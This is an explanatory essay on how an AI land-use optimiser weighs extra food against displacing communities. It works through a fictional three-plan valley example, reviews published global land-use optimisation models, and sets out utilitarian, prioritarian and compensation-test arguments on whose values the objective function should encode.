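# Whose values an AI optimiser should encode when community continuity conflicts with aggregate food security

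## The decision, the terms and an example in numbers

An AI system that plans land, water or food supply for a large population ranks many possible arrangements. Some that score well on total food may require people to leave their land, merge their villages or give up the way they farm. Someone has to decide how much the survival of those communities counts against the extra food, and whose view settles the matter. The people who would eat the food are often not the people who would have to move, and both groups have a serious claim. Governments faced this choice long before computers, when they planned dams and irrigation schemes, but with an optimiser the answer has to be set in advance, as a number or a rule.

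An optimiser is a system that searches many possible plans for those that score best on a stated objective within stated limits. A relief agency with forty lorries and a dozen camps to supply might use one to compare millions of routes. The objective function is the formula that gives each plan its score, for instance the tonnes of food that arrive in a week. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, such as that no camp goes more than ten days without a delivery. The optimiser rejects any plan that breaks this constraint, even one that would deliver twice as much food.

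The agency usually has more than one goal. If it cares about speed as well as tonnage, it needs a weight, the number that sets how much of one good the agency will give up for a unit of another. An agency willing to deliver five tonnes less to arrive a day sooner has put a weight of five tonnes on a day. A good left out of the formula has a weight of zero. If the agency's staff cannot agree on a weight, they can ask for the Pareto front, which is the set of plans that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. This removes the plainly inferior plans, but somebody still has to choose from the rest. More computing power does not help with that choice, because the weight comes from whoever writes the objective.

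### Food security and community continuity

What an optimiser should maximise depends on how food security is defined, and the official definition has changed. In 1974, with prices soaring, the World Food Conference defined it as adequate world supplies of basic foodstuffs. An optimiser that maximises tonnes of grain roughly follows that definition. *The case for a six-dimensional food security framework* (Clapp, Moseley and colleagues, 2021) traces the move away from it. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1981 that famines had struck places where markets held plenty of food, because many people had lost the land, work or other means by which they got it. The definition that UN bodies have used since 1996, with one word added in 2001, therefore requires that everyone can get enough safe and nutritious food at all times.

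A 2020 report to the Committee on World Food Security by the High Level Panel of Experts on Food Security and Nutrition (HLPE-FSN), the UN body that assesses the science on the subject, went further and divided food security into six dimensions. Availability means that enough food of adequate quality exists. Access means that people can reach it and pay for it without giving up other basic needs. Utilisation covers what the body needs to benefit from food, including clean water, sanitation and health care. Stability is protection against sudden shocks and seasonal gaps. Sustainability means maintaining the soil, water, and social and economic systems that later generations will need for their food supply.

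The remaining dimension is agency, the capacity of individuals or groups to choose what they eat, what they grow and how they grow it, and to take part in making food policy. A plan that raises the harvest by taking farming decisions away from several thousand people lowers their food security on this dimension while raising other people's on another. Part of what communities want is therefore already inside the food goal, and it is inaccurate to describe the choice as "food against culture". Agency is also close to food sovereignty, the claim that people should control how they produce, distribute and eat their food.

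The overlap is limited, because agency over food does not cover a burial ground, a language or the habit of living next door to one's cousins. Hungry people outside the community, who have little control over their own diets, also have a claim to agency. The six-part definition, which adds agency and sustainability to the older four parts, also has a weaker standing than the older one. Termine (2024) acknowledged in *Ensuring food security* that the Committee on World Food Security had not formally endorsed it, although she argued that the accepted definition already implied both additions. The fullest case for six dimensions comes from the people who proposed them, since Clapp and her co-authors, including Termine, were the project team for the 2020 report.

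The definition also gives no weights. The panel preferred the word "dimensions" to the usual "pillars" partly because pillars might suggest parts of equal importance in every situation. That is sensible, but it gives an optimiser's designer no guidance on how to weigh availability against agency. A common shortcut is to use aggregate food security, which is summed or averaged over a whole population and can therefore rise while some groups become less food secure.

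Community continuity is the persistence of a group's place, institutions, practices and ties across generations, including change that its members direct. A village that switches from millet to maize, sends half its young people to the city and votes to rebuild on higher ground after a flood has changed enormously but kept its continuity. If an outside agency takes over a village's fields and council, the village loses much of its continuity even if it keeps its houses and festivals. A planner who forbids residents to change their own way of life also damages continuity.

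### Hunger, and what AI does in food systems now

On the food security side of the choice, an estimated 645 million people faced hunger in 2025, according to FAO's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*, the hunger report that five UN agencies issue each year. That was 7.8 per cent of the world's population, down from 8.1 per cent in 2024 and 8.6 per cent in 2022 (UN News, *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions*). Africa, with 309 million hungry people, overtook Asia, with 292 million. FAO's simulations project that 510 to 520 million people will still be hungry in 2030, without accounting for possible extreme weather in 2026 and 2027.

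These estimates have a wide margin. In the United Nations' *Press Conference by Máximo Torero* (2026), FAO's chief economist gave a range of 608 to 696 million for 2025. He also said that moderate or severe food insecurity, a broader measure, affected about 30 per cent of people in rural areas and 22 per cent in cities. So the residents of a farming valley may well be short of food themselves.

Hunger on this scale exists despite a large total food supply. FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2022* (2024) puts world supply in 2022 at 2,985 kilocalories per person per day, well above the 2,100 that relief agencies use to plan emergency rations. So, as Sen argued, extra food helps the hungry only if they can get it. Local output still matters, because a poor district that cannot afford imports gains little from a surplus on another continent.

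The best recent survey of AI in food systems is HLPE-FSN's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Digitalization and Data Governance for Food Security and Nutrition* (2026), a background note for a UN forum in Rome that June. The panel found that most of the proven advances come from tools built for a specific purpose, such as forecasting yields and droughts, scheduling irrigation or spotting crop disease. These tools include optimisers, which relief organisations use to design delivery networks and choose routes that reach more people at lower cost. Agents that could coordinate buying, transport and risk assessment with little supervision remain rare in food systems. An AI that redraws a province's settlement pattern on its own authority is therefore some way from present practice, though researchers have published land-use models that make the underlying trade-offs.

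The HLPE-FSN panel found that AI's best-documented gains are in availability, through higher productivity, and in stability, through early warning. It found agency most under threat, because access to AI is unequal and authorities may hand decisions to opaque systems whose results nobody can easily explain or appeal against. The panel also warned that systems trained on historical data may favour intensive farming of single crops, because the data mostly describe that kind of farming. A planner who relies on today's tools will therefore get the most help with availability, which a big grain scheme improves, and the least with agency, which the scheme puts at risk.

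Four months later, Alliance Bioversity International - CIAT, an agricultural research organisation, gave a similar picture in *Who decides what AI does to our food?*, its report on the discussion. The benefits were real but narrower than promised, and the evidence on diets and access to food was much thinner than the evidence on forecasting.

### A valley and three plans

A fictional valley has 5,000 residents and 2,920 hectares of farmland. A national planning agency wants to know whether to convert the valley into a mechanised grain scheme, and its optimiser returns three plans. Plan A converts all the farmland and moves everyone. Plan B converts 60 per cent of the farmland and moves 1,000 people. Plan C changes nothing.

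Each converted hectare yields 3 tonnes of grain a year more than it does now, so Plan A adds 2,920 × 3 = 8,760 tonnes a year. The British minister Hilary Benn told Parliament that 2,100 kilocalories is equivalent to about 600 grams of grain (Hansard, 2004), or 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram. At that rate, Plan A's extra grain holds 30.66 billion kilocalories. One person on 2,100 kilocalories a day needs 766,500 a year, so the extra grain is enough for full rations for 40,000 people.

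But most hungry people already eat something and need only the calories they lack. If each person is short 300 kilocalories a day, or 109,500 a year, the same grain covers the shortfall for 280,000 people.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land converted (hectares) | 2,920 | 1,752 | 0 |
| Extra grain per year (tonnes) | 8,760 | 5,256 | 0 |
| People who must move | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
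| Full rations supplied (2,100 kcal a day) | 40,000 | 24,000 | 0 |
| Or: daily shortfalls of 300 kcal closed | 280,000 | 168,000 | 0 |

The calculation favours the scheme in several ways. Three extra tonnes per hectare is ambitious, since Africa's average cereal yield in 2020 was only about 2.4 tonnes per hectare below the world average. The example ignores seed, spoilage and animal feed, and it assumes that every kilogram reaches someone who needs it. Grain alone is not a full diet, and the planning standard in the Food Security Cluster's *Food Assistance*, a handbook page for relief coordinators, also requires protein, fat and 19 micronutrients.

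The larger figure, 280,000, needs particular care. In FAO's *Depth of hunger*, which uses 1996–98 data, most chronically hungry people lacked between 100 and 400 kilocalories a day, so 300 is a reasonable illustration. But FAO added that people with the more moderate deficits generally had enough starchy staples but lacked pulses, vegetables, oils and animal foods. For many of them, more grain would be the wrong remedy unless its sale paid for something else.

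Even with the figures taken at face value, the optimiser cannot choose between the plans. All three lie on the Pareto front, since each step towards more food moves more people. (A fourth plan that moved 2,000 people for 4,000 tonnes would drop out, because Plan B does better on both counts.) To get a single winner the agency has to supply a weight. Let the score be

score = full rations supplied − w × people who must move

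where w is the number of rations that the agency would give up to spare one person from moving. Going from Plan C to Plan B gains 24,000 rations for 1,000 moves, or 24 rations per move. Going on from B to A gains 16,000 more for another 4,000 moves, only 4 per move. So Plan A wins if w is below 4, Plan B wins between 4 and 24, and Plan C wins above 24. At w = 8, Plan A scores zero, exactly level with doing nothing, while Plan B scores 16,000.

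Agronomy cannot determine whether w should be 3 or 30. The choice of unit can also sway whoever sets w. Measured in closed shortfalls, the same two thresholds become 28 and 168 people helped per person moved, which makes the case for moving people sound much stronger although the amount of grain is the same.

The formula is also crude because it counts the people who move but not the effects on their community. The 1,000 people in Plan B might be one entire village, or one household in five from every village in the valley. Both versions get the same score, although the first ends a community and the second might weaken all of them, and residents could reasonably disagree about which is worse. The formula also doesn't account for whether the 1,000 agreed to go. A constraint could rule out any plan that moves people against their will, but the outcome would then depend on whether residents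 agree and who may agree on their behalf.

Four positions have serious defenders. Some people weigh everyone's need equally and add up gains and losses across different people, a step known as interpersonal aggregation. They favour Plan A if the grain reaches the hungry and does more good than the move does harm. Others defend a community's right to refuse. They treat free, prior and informed consent (agreement given without pressure, before a project starts and with full information) as a constraint, so a refusal rules out Plan A however many rations it would supply. A third group holds that food and continuity have no common measure, and denies that any value of w is the correct one. This position is often part of value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values and none reduces to another or to a single master value. A fourth group wants the residents and the hungry to set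 the weights and constraints themselves, through a procedure that both can accept as fair.

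## What land-use optimisers count and what they leave out

The planning agency in the valley is fictional, but researchers have built optimisers that rearrange real farmland on maps of a district, a country or the whole world. Their published methods show that value judgements enter through the choice of objective, constraints, spatial unit and baseline. Modellers divide the map into cells, and the optimiser cannot distinguish between places within the same cell. The baseline is the situation from which modellers measure gains and losses, so the same plan can look like an improvement on one baseline and a loss on another.

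### A world map for crops, carbon and water

Bayer, Lautenbach and Arneth (2023), in *Benefits and trade-offs of optimizing global land use*, asked how much the world's land could provide if planners could ignore its present use. They first ran LPJ-GUESS, a model that simulates how plants grow in a given climate and soil, ten times with a single land use everywhere: natural vegetation, pasture, or one of four groups of crops with or without irrigation. From these runs they estimated how much carbon, food and spare water each use would yield in every cell of a one-degree grid, whose cells are about 110 kilometres across at the equator. The runs used the climate projected for the 2090s if emissions stay low.

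The optimiser was a genetic algorithm. It starts with many complete maps, scores them, keeps the better ones, and mixes and randomly alters those to produce new maps. It then repeats the process for many rounds. Each map assigned one land use to each cell, so a district with a mix of fields, grazing and woodland became all rice or all forest. The team scored the maps on global totals for crop calories, stored carbon and available water, and collected more than 1,000 maps on the Pareto front.

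The baseline was the land use of 2017, and each global total had to be at least as high as that pattern would give in the same future climate. No country had its own minimum, so a region could lose its entire harvest as long as another region made up the calories.

Averaged across the front, crop production rose by 83 per cent, available water by 8 per cent and stored carbon by 3 per cent. In the maps that put crops first, production nearly tripled. These gains required changing land use on 42 to 50 million square kilometres, between a quarter and a third of the Earth's land surface, and nearly two thirds of the changes were in developing countries. Much of India's cropland became pasture. This has a physical basis, since earlier modelling had found that harvests there would drop steeply if farmers cut irrigation to sustainable levels. But the objective had no term for how the change would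 affect the farmers.

Bayer and her co-authors fixed strict nature reserves as natural vegetation, so the optimiser could not turn them into cropland. They did not protect local traditions or local food supply in the same way. They explained that today's patchwork of land uses partly reflects both, but that the optimisation could not represent them without extra constraints, which they deliberately left out to find the biophysical maximum. Reserves are also easier to include in practice, because their boundaries are available in a ready-made global dataset and there is no equivalent for farming traditions.

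Bayer and colleagues described their figures as theoretical maxima, denied that the front shows a realistic future, and wrote that relocating most of today's cropland "clearly is not realistic", so it would be unfair to read the result as a proposal. They also wrote that communities everywhere need local food and water for their livelihoods, and that a global division of labour would require fair and reliable trade. In *Land Use* (2023), the press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Lautenbach argued that climate change will shift growing areas anyway, so it is better to manage the shift than to let it happen. That is a good reason to doubt a baseline in which everything stays as it is, since some farming communities will lose their fields to drought whether or not anybody plans it. But his argument doesn't help decide how much a planner should give up to keep the other communities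 where they are.

### The price of a constraint

Beyer, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Relocating croplands could drastically reduce the environmental impacts of global food production*, turned the problem round. They held the world's output of each of 25 crops at its present level and looked for the layout that did least environmental damage. More food earns nothing in this design, so someone who thinks the hungry need larger harvests would already object to the objective. The optimiser chose how many hectares of each crop to grow in each cell, about a million numbers in all, so as to

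minimise the sum, over all cells and crops, of H × (α × C + (1 − α) × B)

where H is the area of a crop in a cell, C is the carbon lost per hectare, B is the biodiversity lost per hectare, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The authors called any choice of α "necessarily subjective". In their case not much depends on it, because the same places tend to be good for both carbon and wildlife. Their compromise weight cut the carbon impact of farming by 71 per cent, and caring about carbon alone would have cut it by only 73. A weight matters much more when the goals pull apart, as they do in the valley.

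With crops free to cross borders, the best layout reduced the carbon impact by 71 per cent and the biodiversity impact by 87 per cent. When the team added the constraint that every country had to keep its present output of every crop, the reductions fell to 59 and 77 per cent. The constraint therefore lowered the best achievable reductions by 12 percentage points for carbon and 10 for biodiversity. A constraint can never improve the best achievable result, because it only removes options, but it leaves that result unchanged if the best option is still available.

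This number is useful both to a government that wants to keep its own wheat and to its critics, because it shows how much of the reduction is lost by keeping production within borders. But the loss depends on the rest of the model. The figures above assume mechanised farming with plenty of fertiliser on the new fields. With the medium-input methods that Beyer and his co-authors also tried, the best reductions were 54 and 80 per cent across borders and 35 and 63 per cent within them, so the loss rises to 19 and 17 points. With traditional low-input farming, it is 19 and 28 points. The loss is also a total, so it doesn't show who bears it. A border constraint protects only national harvests, so a plan could satisfy it and still move every farming village in the country.

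Relocating about 15 per cent of production across borders, or about 25 per cent within them, brought roughly half of the full benefit, because a small share of production causes much of the damage. Gains in the valley are also concentrated, with Plan B delivering 60 per cent of the extra grain for 20 per cent of the moves. Where gains are this uneven, a planner can often respect most refusals and lose relatively little, provided that the people on the most valuable land do not refuse.

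Beyer and colleagues wrote that money cannot replace social and cultural assets, and that any relocation of farmland must be consensual. Their equations account for neither. To include consent, a modeller would have to exclude from relocation every grid cell whose farmers refused, and nobody could calculate how much this would worsen the optimiser's result before asking the farmers.

### Making change itself a cost

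Project Resilience, a volunteer effort hosted by the United Nations' telecommunications agency, comes closer to counting continuity. In *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution*, Young, Francon and colleagues (2023) evolved small neural networks that take a grid cell's location and present land use and propose a new mix. The two goals were to cut the long-run carbon emissions from land-use change and to change as little land as possible.

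The second goal is a crude proxy for community continuity. If fields stay as they are, the farmers can probably stay too, but the percentage of land changed is the same whether residents asked for the change or fought it. A village can also lose its council or its tenancies without any field changing use.

Averaging also hides how unevenly land change is spread. Young and his co-authors compared one evolved network with a simple rule that capped the change in every cell at 35 per cent. Both altered just under 20 per cent of the land on average, and the network saved more carbon, 18 tonnes per hectare against 14. Yet it did better than the rule on both goals in only one of 24,204 test cells. It won overall by making very large changes in the few cells where they saved the most carbon. This works well for carbon, but if land change stands for disruption to people's lives, it means upending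 a few places almost completely and leaving the others alone. A cap on each cell, like the one in the simple rule, would prevent this but save less carbon.

The team also placed untouched natural vegetation and cities off limits. They excluded cities because other decision-makers plan them, so they thought the system should not be able to recommend destroying or expanding one. Farmland was not exempt, and the main recommendation was to turn crops into forest. Since this could cause food shortages, the team added a third goal of limiting cropland loss. One of the new networks then removed slightly less cropland and made up for it by removing more pasture. The team had set no goal of limiting pasture loss, so any herders who used that land would have lost it so that crop farmers could keep more of theirs.

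In *Strategic land reallocation enhances carbon sequestration and biodiversity protection*, Gall, Harwood and colleagues (2025) used a constraint to limit land-use change in Great Britain. They divided the country into 814,004 convertible cells, each 500 metres across, and scored plans on carbon, biodiversity and the value of food and timber. They ran 231 sets of weights, from all the weight on one goal to all the weight on another. Without a limit on change, only eight of the 231 sets produced plans that left the country no worse off on any goal, and those plans converted between 52.5 and 60 per cent of the rural land.

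The team then set "conversion budgets", which capped the share of land that could change at 1 per cent or more. Even at 1 per cent, six plans harmed none of the three goals, although a cap that tight allows only small gains. A budget lets ministers see how much more they could gain by allowing more disruption, but it treats all disruption as equal. Gall and colleagues left jobs, cultural preferences and land ownership to later, more detailed studies. They also measured production in pounds, which need not match what a harvest is worth to a household that is short of food.

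### Where residents appear in newer models

Some of the newest models still have no term for residents. Yao (2026), in *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, trained a planner by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a score. The planner covers a 25-by-25-kilometre square on the lake's western shore. It values a hectare of crops at 332 dollars a year, built-up land at 295, trees at 238 and rangeland at 184. Crops rank first only because their figure includes a 35 per cent uplift for regenerative farming. Without it, they would be worth 246 dollars, less than built-up land.

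Yao added bonuses for compact blocks of land and for trees beside the water, and a penalty for crops and buildings there. The trained planner replaced some of the shoreline's crops and buildings with trees. Project Resilience does not move cities, but Yao's planner can move built-up land. On a lake where many people live by fishing, they may need to be on the shore, and the score does not account for that. Yao offers the system as a tool for exploring scenarios, which is a reasonable use, but a planning office that adopted the score would also leave that need out of its plans.

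The order in which a model handles its goals can favour some over others, as a weight would. *Balancing land use for conservation, agriculture, and renewable energy* (Brock, Roehrdanz and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of allocating the world's land up to 2050. When land was allocated to food and energy first, the plans met 94 per cent of the development targets and exposed 674 threatened or near-threatened species to development. When conservation came first, they met 74 per cent of the targets and exposed 510 species. Allocating land for all the goals at once gave results in between.

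How strongly a land-use model protects nature reserves depends on who built it. Brock and her co-authors discouraged building in existing reserves by adding a penalty, but their model still placed some development there, including 7,200 square kilometres in Mongolia. Bayer's team had closed strict reserves completely, while Gall's team left protected areas open to conversion because they wanted to see every option. Any of these teams could have made a similar choice about a community's land, but none gave it a separate category. Brock and colleagues advised against using their global results directly for local planning, and recommended combining the method with local and Indigenous perspectives.

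*Restoration prioritization must be informed by marginalized people* (Fleischman, Coleman and colleagues, 2022) argues against the usual defence of such maps, which is that residents can be considered at a later, local stage. It criticises a global map of priorities for restoring ecosystems that Strassburg and colleagues published in 2020. Strassburg's team estimated the cost of giving up farmland from the market value of its crops. Poor farmers often grow food for their own use and lack the capital for high yields of commercial crops, so by this measure their land looks like the cheapest to take. The map's baseline was also questionable, because it compared farmland with "pre-settlement conditions", which makes the presence of people look like damage. The map marked most of the Indian state of Kerala as a priority, although 33 million people live there and its farms, which mix trees with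 crops, are rich in species.

The modellers replied that they had not meant their maps to guide local restoration directly, according to Mongabay's *Who decides on priorities for ecosystem restoration* (2022). That reply addresses their intentions, but Fleischman and colleagues were also objecting to the sequence, because residents who join after the map is finished have to argue against priorities that more powerful people have already set. Their case on the method is strong, since a bias in the price data would carry over into any local plan that started from the map, however carefully the local planners consulted residents.

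A few modellers have started to include communities in their calculations. Venier-Cambron, Helm and colleagues (2024), in *Representing justice in global land-use scenarios can align biodiversity benefits*, built a scenario for 2050 that protects land that communities depend on for their nutrition, so the model cannot convert it to meet larger-scale goals. Food demand follows a business-as-usual path. In their model, this protection did not compromise the wider food and biodiversity goals.

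That would remove much of the conflict if it held generally, but it is one exploratory scenario. Across the whole world, other land can usually make up the difference, while a poor district that relies on one valley may have no other land. The scenario also protects a use of land without protecting the residents' say over it.

More recent work from the same group makes the value choices easier to see. Venier-Cambron, Scherpenhuijzen and colleagues (2025), in *Land-use scenarios under the Natures Futures Framework*, produced separate projections for different ways of valuing nature. Venier Cambron and Verburg, in *Plural Natures Futures Framework Land-Use Scenario; CLUMondo 2026*, then combined some of the decision rules behind them into a mixed scenario for Europe, but someone still has to choose which rules to combine. In China, Ma, Utaberta and Zainordin used mobile phone data to model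 how village settlements might be redistributed, and included the strength of social connections as a condition. This is the closest any of these models comes to measuring community ties, but it is a rough measure because two villages can exchange many calls and still not want to merge.

A constraint based on land rights needs a map of who holds what. In sub-Saharan Africa, 73 per cent of land is held under local custom (customary tenure), but governments formally recognise only 1 per cent as such, according to Down To Earth's *Nearly 60 per cent of customary lands in 64 countries*. An optimiser that respected only official titles would treat most of that land as free to reassign. The agency could truthfully say that its plan honours all registered rights even if the plan displaced people from land they hold by custom.

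### Three ways to put continuity into the valley plan

The agency in the valley can enter continuity as a weight, as a constraint or as an objective of its own. With a weight, the score works as before, but with food in tonnes:

score = extra tonnes of grain per year − w × people who must move

Plans A and B tie when 8,760 − 5,000w = 5,256 − 1,000w, which gives w = 0.876. Plans B and C tie when 5,256 − 1,000w = 0, so w = 5.256. Plan A therefore wins if w is below 0.876, Plan B wins between 0.876 and 5.256, and Plan C wins above that. (These are the earlier thresholds of 4 and 24 rations in another unit, since a full ration for a year is 0.219 tonnes.) Three sample weights give these scores:

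| w (tonnes a year per person moved) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6,260 | 4,756 | 0 | A |
| 2 | −1,240 | 3,256 | 0 | B |
| 6 | −21,240 | −744 | 0 | C |

The arithmetic cannot justify any of these weights, but it does show how much the result depends on details that look technical. People move once but the grain arrives every year, so if the agency counts twenty harvests, the thresholds become 17.52 and 105.12 tonnes per person. With w still at 6, that change alone would switch the winner from Plan C to Plan A. The yield forecast matters as much. If converted land gained 1.5 tonnes per hectare instead of the forecast 3, both thresholds would halve, and an agency with w = 4 that relied on the forecast would have chosen Plan B when its own values favoured leaving the valley alone. The right choice therefore also depends on whether such schemes deliver the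 promised food.

An optimiser could treat continuity as a constraint by capping the number of people moved. A cap of 1,000 rules out Plan A and makes Plan B the best remaining option, with 3,504 tonnes less grain a year than Plan A. A cap of zero leaves only Plan C, which produces 8,760 tonnes less than Plan A. A cap still weighs people against grain, and does so oddly, because a limit of 1,000 gives no weight to the first 1,000 moves and forbids the next one however much grain it would add.

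A consent rule works differently because the amount by which it reduces food output depends on who agrees. If everyone refuses, the reduction is 8,760 tonnes. If the 1,000 people affected by Plan B agree and the others don't, it is 3,504 tonnes. If all 5,000 agree, there is no reduction.

The third option is to keep food and continuity as separate objectives and show the agency the whole Pareto front. This can reveal plans that a weighted score would never select. Suppose a Plan D moves 3,000 people for 6,500 tonnes. It is on the front because it produces more than Plan B and moves fewer people than Plan A. But it beats Plan A only if w is above 1.13 and beats Plan B only if w is below 0.622, so no weight selects it. Residents might still prefer it, perhaps because it follows the boundaries of existing villages.

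A front still needs a measure of continuity, and the choice of measure can decide which plans survive. Suppose the 5,000 residents live in five villages of 1,000, and the agency counts the villages that keep at least nine tenths of their people. Plan C scores five and Plan A, which empties the valley, scores zero. Plan B scores four if it removes one whole village, but zero if it removes one household in five from every village, because each village then keeps only 80 per cent of its people. In the second case the optimiser would discard Plan B because it ties with Plan A on continuity and produces less grain, even though 4,000 people would still be living at home.

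## The case for weighing everyone's need for food equally

People who favour Plan A usually start with those who would eat the grain. It could feed 40,000 people for a year, most of whom will never see the valley. Supporters argue that each of these people counts exactly as much as each resident, so the agency should choose the plan with the best total of gains and losses. Utilitarians, who hold this position, count the loss of a home or a circle of neighbours as a real harm to the people who suffer it, but they don't think it automatically outweighs other people's need for food.

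### Distance, membership and history

The best-known argument for ignoring distance dates from November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and civil war had made at least nine million people refugees in East Bengal. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) assumed that suffering and death from lack of food are bad. He added that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. Singer argued that it makes no difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, or whether other people could also help.

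Singer granted that we may know better how to help a neighbour, but thought that fast transport and expert observers had largely removed this advantage. In *Outsiders* (2004), he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed his claim that distance itself makes no moral difference. Doubt about whether help will arrive can still change what we ought to do. The agency may therefore give less weight to grain that will probably rot on the way to a distant city, but it must still weigh the needs of the people there equally.

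On this view, belonging to a community doesn't strengthen a person's claim either. Singer held that preventing starvation outside our own society is at least as pressing as upholding property norms within it. He quoted Thomas Aquinas, who taught that the division of property must not stop people from meeting their needs. A land title would therefore not be enough to decide what happens to the valley.

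Supporters of Plan A can also argue from history. A group may farm good soil because its ancestors arrived first, won a war or pleased a colonial official, while the same events may have driven other families onto land that barely feeds them. A planner who takes today's settlement pattern as the baseline lets those events determine who eats. This is a good reason not to assume that the present pattern is fair, but it doesn't show that a new one would be fairer. Powerful people would decide the new pattern too, and the valley's residents may themselves live there because someone forced their grandparents off better land.

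Singer's principle is also not enough on its own to justify Plan A. In his examples, people give up their own money, whereas Plan A takes other people's homes. He included "doing something that is wrong in itself" among the sacrifices of comparable importance, so someone who thinks forced removal is wrong in itself can accept the whole principle and still reject Plan A. To defend the plan, a utilitarian must also claim that moving people against their will is acceptable when it does enough good.

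### Extra weight for the worse off

Economists write such views as social welfare functions, formulas that score each possible outcome for society as a whole. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes the utilitarian version as the sum of everyone's utility, or well-being, weighted equally. If a modeller also assumes that every unit of consumption adds the same utility, maximising this sum means maximising total consumption, regardless of who gets it. Programming an optimiser to maximise tonnes of grain relies on a similar assumption, which few utilitarians would defend because a kilogram of grain benefits a hungry person far more than a well-fed one.

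Prioritarians go a step further. They hold that even an equal gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose the agency could measure well-being from 0 to 100. (Whether anyone can compare different people's well-being in this way is disputed, as is the economist John Harsanyi's theorem in support of adding it up.) A full ration raises a hungry person from 9 to 16, and moving lowers a resident from 64 to 36. Going from Plan B to Plan A supplies four more rations for each extra person moved. A utilitarian compares

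4 × (16 − 9) = 28 points gained with 64 − 36 = 28 points lost

and finds the two plans level. A prioritarian might take the square root of each level before subtracting, which makes changes near the bottom count for more:

4 × (√16 − √9) = 4 gained, against √64 − √36 = 2 lost.

Plan A now wins. But suppose the residents are poor as well, and moving takes them from 29 to 1. They still lose 28 points, so the utilitarian still sees a tie. The prioritarian's loss rises to √29 − √1 = 4.39, which is more than 4, so Plan B wins. These results also give values for w, here in rations per person moved:

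| | Loss per move | Gain per ration | w | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, both cases | 28 | 7 | 4 | A and B tie |
| Prioritarian, residents fall from 64 to 36 | 2 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Prioritarian, residents fall from 29 to 1 | 4.39 | 1 | 4.39 | B |

The theory therefore supplies a weight, which agronomy could not, but only after somebody has chosen the curve and estimated the losses. A curve that flattens faster than the square root would give the worst off more priority. The extreme case is the rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, regardless of what everyone else would gain. The case of the poor residents is quite realistic, since food insecurity is more common in the countryside than in cities. Evidence is needed to establish how much worse off displaced people become.

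### Whether the winners have to pay

Some economists prefer a test that avoids measuring well-being. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed it in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay.

Suppose the valley's extra grain is worth 200 dollars a tonne after costs, and each resident would accept 300 dollars a year for having to move.

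| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of extra grain per year (dollars) | 1,752,000 | 1,051,200 |
| Payment that would satisfy those who move (dollars) | 1,500,000 | 300,000 |
| Surplus (dollars) | 252,000 | 751,200 |
| Full rations if nobody pays | 40,000 | 24,000 |
| Full rations if grain sales fund the payments | about 5,750 | about 17,150 |

Both plans pass when compared with doing nothing. If the payments stay hypothetical, Plan A feeds more people. If the agency sells grain to make the payments, Plan A has 1,260 tonnes left for the hungry and Plan B has 3,756, so Plan B feeds about three times as many. A donor or a tax on richer citizens could cover the payments and leave all the grain for the hungry, but the agency would need that money before it clears the valley. An optimiser designed on the assumption that the payments will be made will favour the wrong plan if the money never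 comes.

The usual defence of hypothetical payment is that governments carry out many projects, so people who lose from one will gain from others. That is plausible for a country that builds roads in every district, but much less so if planners keep looking for cheap land, because the same poor farmers may then lose each time. The sums also reflect wealth. A farmer may settle for 300 dollars because he is desperate, and a hungry family may be unable to offer anything for grain that would keep it alive. A prioritarian should therefore be wary of a plan that passes the test while the losers stay unpaid. The test also has no good way to handle a resident who would refuse any sum, because one person can make every plan fail if the agency takes the refusal literally.

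### Whose goals the optimiser serves

An optimiser can do exactly what the agency wants and still ignore the welfare of the residents, the hungry or both. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on other people. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. If a ministry wants cheap grain for the capital, an optimiser that finds the cheapest way to get it is directly aligned even if 5,000 people end up destitute. A system built for the valley's council could fail in the opposite way, by serving the residents well but leaving the hungry out of its objective.

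The gap between the two kinds of alignment consists largely of externalities, which Korinek and Balwit define as effects on others who have neither agreed to them nor been compensated. By this definition, an externality remains if the winners could compensate the losers but do not. Korinek and Balwit do not want to eliminate every externality, however. In their example, a system that creates great value may still be worth using even though it displaces some jobs. A socially aligned optimiser could therefore choose Plan A, provided its objective included the residents' losses.

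Korinek and Balwit also see two limits to this approach. First, even an altruistic operator becomes a dictator if he acts on a mistaken idea of what society prefers and no democratic process corrects him. Second, society may agree on only some comparisons. Almost everyone may prefer feeding people to letting grain rot, but not agree on how to rank Plans A, B and C. In that case there is no social preference among those plans for the optimiser to follow, and the utilitarian formula is one contested proposal among several.

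Utilitarians don't have to put their formula into the software. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates the rule an AI system uses to combine people's preferences from the standard that makes an outcome right, and warns that adding up stated preferences may not track welfare. A utilitarian who thinks planners habitually overestimate harvests could support a hard limit on forced moves, because the limit might lead to better results than an optimiser that relies on the forecasts.

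### Many small gains against a few grave losses

When gains and losses are added up, tiny gains to enough people can outweigh large losses to a smaller group, which troubles many people who care about hunger. On the scale used above, moving all 5,000 residents from 64 to 36 is a loss of 140,000 points. If a scheme relieved no hunger and only made bread slightly cheaper in the cities, each customer might gain a hundredth of a point. Fourteen million customers' gains would equal the residents' loss, and any more would outweigh it. Giving extra weight to the worse off changes how many customers it takes, but some number would still be enough.

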